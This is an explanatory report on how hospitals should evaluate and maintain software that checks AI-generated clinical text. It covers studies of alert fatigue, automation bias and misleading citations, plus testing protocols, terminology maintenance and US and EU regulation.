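Some alerts have little to do with patient safety. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes a hospital's survey of its physicians about 35 types of prescription alert. The alerts they disliked most were largely administrative, such as a notice that the hospital would lose money on prescriptions for seven or more drugs. The hospital then removed two types, one of which asked for no immediate action, because it judged the risk of doing so to be minimal. That judgement doesn't show whether doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

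Better evidence comes from a randomised trial in nine intensive care units, where the software warned only about drug combinations that the researchers considered high-risk. Patients received 12 per cent fewer of those combinations, according to *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, from AONL, an American association of nurse leaders. So in this setting, fewer warnings led to modestly safer prescribing.

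The form of an alert matters too. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* compares three levels of alert at a specialist hospital. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9 per cent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2 per cent, and reminders stopped about 1 per cent (517 of 52,146). The hospital used different levels for different problems, so the differences partly reflect how serious the problems were.

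Even when doctors act on alerts, patients may not benefit. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*. The alerts roughly doubled the odds that clinicians changed a prescription. The odds of the harmful interactions the alerts were meant to prevent fell by 14 per cent, but the uncertainty ranged from a 44 per cent fall to a 34 per cent rise. Acceptance rates are therefore a weak measure of whether a checker makes care safer.

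### What happens when the AI is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested score for how suspicious the image looked, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. As *Augmentation or erosion?* reports, accuracy collapsed on those 12:

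| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI product was fictitious and its error rate was high, so these percentages don't apply directly to daily practice. The opening run of correct suggestions is most relevant to checkers. A checker can be almost perfect at recognising invented codes, and clinicians who see it do this well for weeks may also trust its much less reliable verdicts on treatment claims.

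Language models have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others, and the difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the others.

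These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the planted errors had no effect on those cases, the adjusted drop on the other three was about 28 points. The training evidently didn't prevent this drop, but every participant was trained, so the trial can't show whether training helped. Both groups received advice, so part of the gap may come from one group losing correct advice on those three cases. Physicians with no advice might have scored somewhere in between.

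In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, and in the rest it produced diagnoses in the background without showing them. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8 per cent of consultations. Doctors who couldn't see it made the same mistake in 38.8 per cent, because the cases were difficult and misled both the doctors and the software.

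The suggestion itself therefore accounts for at most 17 points of the agreement, and the difference was not statistically significant. With so few doctors, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Overall, doctors did better with the assistant, listing the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations, compared with 62.3 per cent without it. However, the doctors without it had no reference books or search tools, and at least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

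Doctors can also trust AI too little. *AI Consilium* summarises a randomised trial in which GPT-4 did well on its own but did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning when they had access to it. A checker that often raises false alarms could add to this distrust by making doctors doubt correct text.

### Do citations help doctors spot errors?

Showing clinicians the evidence behind an answer is a common remedy for misplaced trust. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians from 21 countries who worked in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one alone, they saw the answer from an AI system called CORA with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own. Across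 the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

Their ratings of the citations were closely tied to whether they followed the advice, good or bad:

| Situation | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
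| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Doctors who thought the citations supported a wrong answer gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof even when it lacks the fact that settles the question. A knowledge graph can create the same impression. If a checker marks the sentence about daily methotrexate as supported, a doctor who sees the mark has less reason to notice the dose.

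The study doesn't prove that the citations caused the doctors to give in, because Chanda and colleagues didn't vary the citations at random, and a doctor who already found the wrong answer convincing may have rated its citations more generously. The number of wrong answers was also small, but the gap between 34.8 and 92 per cent is too large to be due to chance alone. The researchers had hidden the names of the guidelines and textbooks, so the doctors were reacting only to the text. Showing a well-known name, such as SNOMED CT or UpToDate, next to a verdict might make it even more persuasive.

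Other kinds of evidence can mislead in the same way. Chanda and colleagues cite a study of non-experts in which citations raised people's stated trust in a model's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. They also cite a study in which heatmaps, which highlight the part of an image behind a diagnosis, made radiologists defer faster to both right and wrong diagnoses. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

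None of these experiments tested a tick or a "verified" label from a separate checker, or compared labels showing different levels of confidence. A tick could be more harmful than a citation because it gives the reader nothing to examine, or less harmful if doctors take it to mean only that the software found no problem.

### What clinicians say and what they do

Surveys measure reported trust, while experiments measure reliance, or what people do with the advice, and their results can conflict. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that physicians were often sceptical of language models because they couldn't see how the model had obtained the evidence for a diagnosis. It concludes that they are unlikely to adopt such diagnoses in high-risk cases without a transparent justification. But in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, convincing-looking justifications were associated with doctors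 accepting wrong answers. Giving doctors the evidence they ask for could therefore raise their trust without making them better at rejecting errors.

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an often-quoted survey in which 91.8 per cent of 70 clinicians had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7 per cent thought these could harm patients. The sample is weaker than this suggests, because only 23 of the 75 people who took part between September and December 2024 were physicians. Of the others, 29 were medical researchers and 15 were data scientists or analysts.

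The figure of 91.8 per cent doesn't fit 70 answers either, since 64 people would be 91.4 per cent and 65 would be 92.9 per cent. It does fit 56 out of 61, and 61 people answered a related question in the survey. The paper's detailed account gives 37 as the number who had encountered hallucinations, or 61 per cent of 61. Literature reviews were the most common setting, with 38 mentions, while summaries of health records had only four. The survey shows that people who use these models in medicine and research often run into false statements, but it is poor evidence of how often doctors do so while treating patients.

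Of the respondents who described how they handled errors, 85 per cent said they checked other sources, 12 people asked colleagues and 11 ignored the wrong output. These answers may reflect what people think they ought to do rather than what they do.

In a larger evaluation, reported in a 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues studied Epic IP Insights at a group of seven hospitals. The tool summarises patients' notes inside the hospital's record system. According to *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), a summary of the preprint by the health technology company Yesil Science, 97.8 per cent of the clinicians surveyed found the tool easy to use. Only 45.9 per cent were comfortable relying on it with little verification, and 46.1 per cent used it frequently.

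The researchers also built a checker that split each summary into small factual units. It flagged 11.79 per cent of 40,452 units as hallucinated, or about seven in an average summary. In a test of only five summaries, the checker had agreed with physicians on 96.95 per cent of units. If all the disagreements were false alarms, the true hallucination rate would be nearer 9 per cent. The summary tool drew on only 5.8 per cent of each patient's notes on average, so a summary could leave out important facts without containing any invented ones.

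Nearly half of the surveyed clinicians would rely on the tool with little checking, which is worrying given about seven flagged details per summary. Yesil Science, however, interprets the survey as a sign that clinicians are sceptical. The survey can't show whether the first group does rely on the tool this way, or whether the sceptical half check its output.

In a pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York, a tool in the record system drafted summaries of hospital stays for 100 general medicine admissions. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of summaries written by physicians. But senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. The junior doctors may have edited less because the drafts read well.

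### Would a separate "not covered" verdict help?

Telling clinicians which statements the checker couldn't assess seems an obvious way to reduce both problems, because it would replace many false alarms with a milder message and stop unverified text from looking approved. None of these studies tested a "not covered" verdict with clinicians, though Chanda and colleagues suggest testing something similar, a flag for weak search results.

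The CORA results suggest that doctors might read a "not covered" verdict as "false". When most of the doctors who rated a question found none of its citations supportive, CORA was still right 65.8 per cent of the time. Yet when doctors had the wrong answer and saw no supporting citation, they switched to CORA's correct answer only 34 per cent of the time. If a "not covered" label had the same effect on a discharge note, doctors would catch more errors but might also delete true details that the reference lacks, such as a rare diagnosis or a new drug. Bahamonde (2026), a physician, points out in the opinion piece *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts* that unverified is not the same as false. The label may need to say this explicitly.

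Doctors might also ignore the label. With the narrower reference in the earlier example, the checker would be unable to assess about four claims in a ten-claim note, while with the broader one, about half of such notes would contain a claim it couldn't assess. Doctors who see four labels in every note may treat them like the reminders that stopped 1 per cent of prescriptions. Doctors would be more likely to heed the label if it appeared only on claims that could hurt someone if wrong, such as a dose or an allergy.

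Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would suit this question. Researchers would show doctors right and wrong answers with evidence that proves them, only matches their topic or contradicts them, or with no evidence. Adding a group of doctors who see the label "not covered" would show whether it makes them check a statement, delete it or ignore it.

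## How should a hospital test and maintain a checker?

A hospital should test a checker on its own notes, with some errors planted in them. Clinicians should then review a random sample of the outputs the checker passes, as well as the ones it flags. The hospital has to repeat the test whenever the reference, the model or the local settings change. Published studies rarely go this far, so they are a poor guide to how a checker will perform in a particular hospital.

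### How thin is current testing?

*Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 157 studies of medical systems in which a language model retrieves sources before it answers. Like checkers, these systems depend on a good source, a search that finds the right entry, and text that agrees with that entry.

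| What the study reported | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any evaluation of grounding, meaning whether the retrieved evidence supported the answer | 41 of 157 | 26.1% |
| Verification in fine detail, such as claim by claim | 22 of 157 | 14% |
| How the system handled conflicting evidence | 9 of 157 | 5.7% |
| A separate test of the search | 47 of 157 | 29.9% |
| A test in a clinical workflow, a prospective study or live use | 17 of 157 | 10.8% |
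| Whether the graph itself was sound, in systems that used one | 6 of 27 | 22.2% |

The remaining 140 studies tested their systems only offline. Zhao and colleagues counted what the papers reported, so some researchers may have done more testing than they described. Many of the systems were also early prototypes that were not ready for a trial on a ward.

Human review was often weak too. Clinicians or other people judged the outputs in 94 of the studies, but only 26 of these reported how well the judges agreed with each other. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by Yang and Ko, reviewed 71 studies in which people rated what models wrote about health. The panels usually had five members or fewer, most often clinicians from a single specialty, and many used scoring rules the researchers had made up. If a vendor reports that clinicians validated its checker, a hospital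 should ask how many took part and how often they disagreed.

### A test in six steps

The failures that researchers have found in checkers suggest the following test.

1. **Collect local notes.** Staff take a random sample of recent model drafts from each department, along with the patients' charts. The sample should keep the abbreviations, misspellings and old codes of everyday work. The hospital stores a fixed copy and doesn't share it with the vendor, who could otherwise tune the checker to it.
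2. **Plant errors.** Staff copy notes that clinicians have confirmed as correct and change one detail in each. They then count how many of the changes the checker flags, separately for each kind of error.
3. **Add correct statements that the reference lacks.** These measure false alarms caused by gaps. New releases are a convenient source. For example, a checker that still holds the March 2026 US edition of SNOMED CT should return "not covered", and not "contradicted", for a correct diagnosis that NLM added in September.
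4. **Run the checker silently.** The checker processes live drafts for a few weeks and stores its verdicts, but clinicians don't see them. This shows how many flags a normal day would produce without affecting any patient's care.
5. **Have clinicians review both flagged and passed claims.** Two clinicians judge each claim separately, without seeing the verdict, since a "supported" label could sway them. They should use the chart and current clinical references. If they use only the checker's own reference, they will repeat its mistakes.
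6. **Sort the results.** Staff report the false alarms and missed errors for each type of relation, such as *treats*, *causes* or *is contraindicated in*, and trace each wrong verdict to the step that caused it.

The planted errors should cover every kind of check that the vendor offers, and some that it doesn't:

| Planted error | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A code that doesn't exist | Whether the checker has the right code list |
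| A real code for a related condition | Whether it compares the code with the note |
| Methotrexate daily instead of weekly | Whether it checks doses |
| "No sign of pneumonia" with "no" deleted | Whether it compares the sentence with the chart |
| A drug that interacts with the patient's medicines | Whether the rule exists and is switched on locally |
| An invented drug name | What happens to a phrase that it can't link |

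Planted errors are often more obvious than real ones, and Liu and colleagues found that models catch obvious errors more easily. The hospital should therefore add the real mistakes that clinicians find in step 5 to its test set.

Results for each relation type matter because an average can hide weak performance on one type, such as gene-disease links in the MedRAGChecker study. If a checker combines text with a graph through a rule such as selective gating, staff should test the checker with the rule on and off.

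By tracing each wrong verdict to its cause, a hospital can work out who can fix it. If the software linked "ED" to the wrong condition, the vendor has to correct it. If somebody switched off a warning, the pharmacy department can switch it back on. If the reference is wrong or lacks the relevant information, the hospital has to tell the people who maintain it. The SNOMED CT quality framework by Lee and colleagues gives standard labels for such faults.

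After the silent run, a small group of clinicians can pilot the checker. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a pilot should measure how much time clinicians spend and whether they trust the system too much or too little, and that someone should be responsible for safety while it runs.

### Why clinicians must review what the checker passes

Reviewing only the flagged outputs takes less work and shows how many flags are false alarms, but it can't reveal missed errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the open-world checker with the narrower reference flagged 88 claims, of which 60 were real errors. A pharmacist who reviewed those 88 would correctly report that 68 per cent of the flags were right, but wouldn't know how many errors the other 912 claims contained. They contained 40, so the checker had caught 60 per cent of the errors.

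Clinicians don't have to read everything that the checker passes. Suppose they review a random sample of $n$ passed claims and find no errors. The highest error rate $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with this result, called the upper 95 per cent limit, is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

The left side is the chance that $n$ randomly chosen claims are all correct if a share $p$ of the passed claims is wrong. For 300 claims, $p$ is 0.0099, or about 1 per cent. If the true rate were higher than that, a sample of 300 would contain at least one error more than 95 per cent of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of claims reviewed gives approximately $p$.

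| Passed claims reviewed | Errors found | Upper 95% limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

A good checker can easily miss the 1 per cent limit in a test of 300 claims. If 0.5 per cent of the claims it passes are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample is only 22 per cent. A hospital that needs to show an error rate below 1 per cent should plan for a larger sample or a second round.

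The hospital should sample claims marked "supported" separately from those marked "not covered", because their error rates can be very different. In the example, the checker passed 912 claims. It marked 539 as supported, of which about three were wrong (0.6 per cent). It marked the other 373 as not covered because it had nothing to compare them with, and 37 of those were wrong (10 per cent). A single sample of 300 passed claims would contain about 13 errors, nearly all in the "not covered" group, and would give little idea of how far clinicians could trust the "supported" label.

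The limit is on the error rate per claim, and the rate per note is higher. If 1 per cent of passed claims are wrong and a note has ten claims, nearly one note in ten contains an error. Errors in one note tend to have a common cause, such as an outdated problem list, so 300 claims from 30 notes are much weaker evidence than one claim from each of 300 notes. If the hospital wants a separate limit for each of six relation types, 300 claims give only 50 per type, and finding no errors in 50 gives an upper limit of 5.8 per cent.

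Random samples are also bad at finding rare errors. If one in 10,000 claims that the checker passes is a fatal dosing mistake, a sample of 300 passed claims will almost certainly contain none, but a large hospital could still produce one every few days. Planting such errors in the checker's input is the practical way to test whether it catches them.

### Repeating the test

The hospital should rerun the fixed test set before installing a new release of the reference, a new model, or a new version of the checker, and after changing which warnings are on. Pinning versions lets staff run the old and new releases on the same notes and review only the verdicts that changed. If a new release changes a claim from supported to contradicted, a clinician decides which release was right.

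Some changes come from the patients and doctors instead of the software. For example, a new clinic may bring in diagnoses that the reference covers badly. Checking a small monthly sample of passed claims would detect this, but rerunning the old test set wouldn't. For live systems, Zhao and colleagues recommend recording incidents, setting thresholds in advance that trigger action, and having a way to restore the previous version. They also list a familiar failure, "surveillance without remediation", in which staff collect the numbers but nobody acts on them.

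### Getting gaps back to the maintainers

When a test finds a gap in SNOMED CT, American users can report it through an online service. According to SNOMED International's *US CRS User Guide*, they can ask to add or remove a concept, name or relation, and must justify each request. Editors first investigate requests that point to a possible error, and give all others the same priority. A wrong is-a relation should qualify as a possible error, but a missing one might not, so the hospital should describe any wrong results that the missing relation causes.

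How long a hospital waits for a missing concept depends on when it reports the gap. SNOMED International's *Service Level Agreement for International CRS* promises to consider requests made between 14 October and 15 April for a release no later than July, and those made between 16 April and 13 October for a release no later than January. Waiting for the next US edition adds about two months. If a hospital reports a missing concept on 20 April 2026 and the editors accept it, the concept could take until the March 2027 US edition to appear, more than ten months later. Complex requests may take longer. The agreement has a target of 90 per cent, and it counts a request as dealt with even if the editors have only assigned it a tracking number for later work.

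Each country or submitter can make at most 150 requests of the same type in a period of about six months, so larger batches need a separate arrangement. For example, a search by Abeysinghe and colleagues found 982 possible missing relations, several times the limit. If the editors ask a question about a request and get no answer within 60 days, they close it.

Editors also reject many reasonable requests because they fall outside SNOMED CT's purpose. SNOMED International's *Adjudication for Content Requests* requires new content to be useful internationally, so a concept that matters only in the United States belongs in the US edition. Editors would also reject requests to record symptoms that vary from patient to patient, so a checker that needs such facts has to get them from another reference.

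Requests to other terminologies also wait in queues. LOINC receives hundreds of requests a year, covering thousands of possible terms, according to its page *Your request has been submitted*, and it publishes the current median waiting time. *Change Requests*, from Germany's federal institute for medicines and medical devices (BfArM), warns that laboratories can't use a requested code until LOINC publishes it, except for some special terms for urgent use. The wait may get shorter, because LOINC plans to replace its two releases a year with monthly ones from March 2027, according to Monico's *LOINC Announces Transition to Monthly Release Cadence*.

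In the meantime, a hospital can add the concept to a local extension, its own supplement to the terminology. The new concept needs an is-a relation to an existing one, or the checker can't connect it to any rule. When the official concept arrives, somebody has to link the local one to it, or the hospital will have two codes for one condition.

### Can language models help maintain the reference?

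Language models can draft definitions and relations much faster than human editors. Feng, Chu and colleagues (2026, *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions*) built a system that uses a language model to write these drafts and checks each one against the ontology. They tested it on the Disease Ontology and on Uberon, an anatomy ontology, with two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B.

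The model receives the name of a concept and its parents, and writes a definition. It then extracts relations from the definition, such as "part of the skull". Software looks up each relation and entity in the ontology. If any are missing, the model gets a list of the failures and writes a new definition, up to five times. Definitions that pass go to a reasoner, which tests whether the new relations contradict the rest of the ontology. If they do, the model revises the relations but not the text.

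On a set of 973 anatomy concepts with strict logical constraints, repairs reduced the share of the untrained Qwen model's drafts that failed the lookup from 52.3 to 2.5 per cent. On diseases that the ontology added or first defined in 2024, the rate fell from 67.0 to 37.8 per cent. After fine-tuning on existing definitions, the same model failed on only 1.6 per cent of those diseases before any repair.

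A draft can pass these checks and still be wrong. With the fine-tuned Qwen model, 946 of the 973 anatomy drafts passed both the lookup and the reasoner, but only 21 per cent of the relations extracted from its first drafts matched those that human curators had recorded. Some of the rest may be true relations that the curators had left out, but the software can't distinguish these from mistakes. A draft that names the wrong bone will pass if that bone is in the ontology and no rule forbids the combination.

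The reasoner can only find contradictions with written rules. It found none in the Disease Ontology, but only 26 of the 11,454 concepts there had strong constraints, so the result is little reassurance that the ontology is free of errors. Feng and colleagues also had to use a less thorough reasoner because the more thorough one didn't finish even with 400 gigabytes of memory. The logic repair doesn't change the text, so a definition could still contain a false statement after the model has deleted the matching relation.

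Feng and colleagues intend human curators to review the drafts. This review is essential if the reference will later be used to check a model. Suppose a model drafts an is-a relation that wrongly classes every arterial dissection as an aneurysm, and a curator accepts it. A hospital then loads the new release into its checker. When the same model adds an aneurysm to the note of a patient with a dissection, the checker finds the relation and returns "supported". The clinician sees what looks like independent confirmation, but the relation came from the model being checked.

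A different model could cause the same problem if it shares the first one's errors. Maintainers can reduce the risk by labelling every model-drafted entry and asking curators to confirm it in a published source before they see the model's explanation. A hospital could then also run its test set with and without the labelled entries. Any claim that only those entries support needs a human reviewer.

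### What regulators require

In the United States, many checkers for clinicians need no review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets it. The guidance is final but not legally binding. Software falls outside the definition if it meets four conditions:

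- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
- It works with medical information, such as the patient's record or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to health professionals and doesn't replace or direct their judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

FDA lists warnings about drug interactions and allergies as an example of software that can qualify as a non-device. A checker that silently deletes a drug from a plan probably wouldn't qualify, because it replaces the doctor's judgement. A checker for stroke drug orders probably wouldn't either, because FDA considers that clinicians making time-critical decisions can't properly review the reasons for a recommendation. Software that gives recommendations to patients remains a device, and this could include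 a checker built into a medical chatbot.

The guidance also recommends that the reference information come from "well-understood and accepted sources", such as peer-reviewed research, clinical guidelines, and reference works from government agencies or professional bodies. Developers should keep the information up to date and display its source, with the date or version of any guideline. For interaction warnings, FDA suggests a direct link to a trusted source such as DailyMed, the government's site for drug labels. A knowledge graph that software assembled from many databases may not meet this standard unless it shows the source of each relation.

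The FDA also recommends that the software alert the clinician to missing or unexpected data and to what is unknown for that patient. A separate "not covered" verdict fits this advice well, while a closed-world checker fits it poorly because it reports every gap as an error. But the guidance doesn't set a minimum coverage for the reference or a maximum rate of missed errors, so a checker can satisfy it and still miss many mistakes.

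The European Union is stricter about the same kind of software. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by the French trade association Snitem and Philips France, that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses. Under the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher. An independent body must assess it before sale, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring it afterwards. The EU's 2024 AI Act is due to add duties such as record-keeping and human oversight for such devices that use AI.
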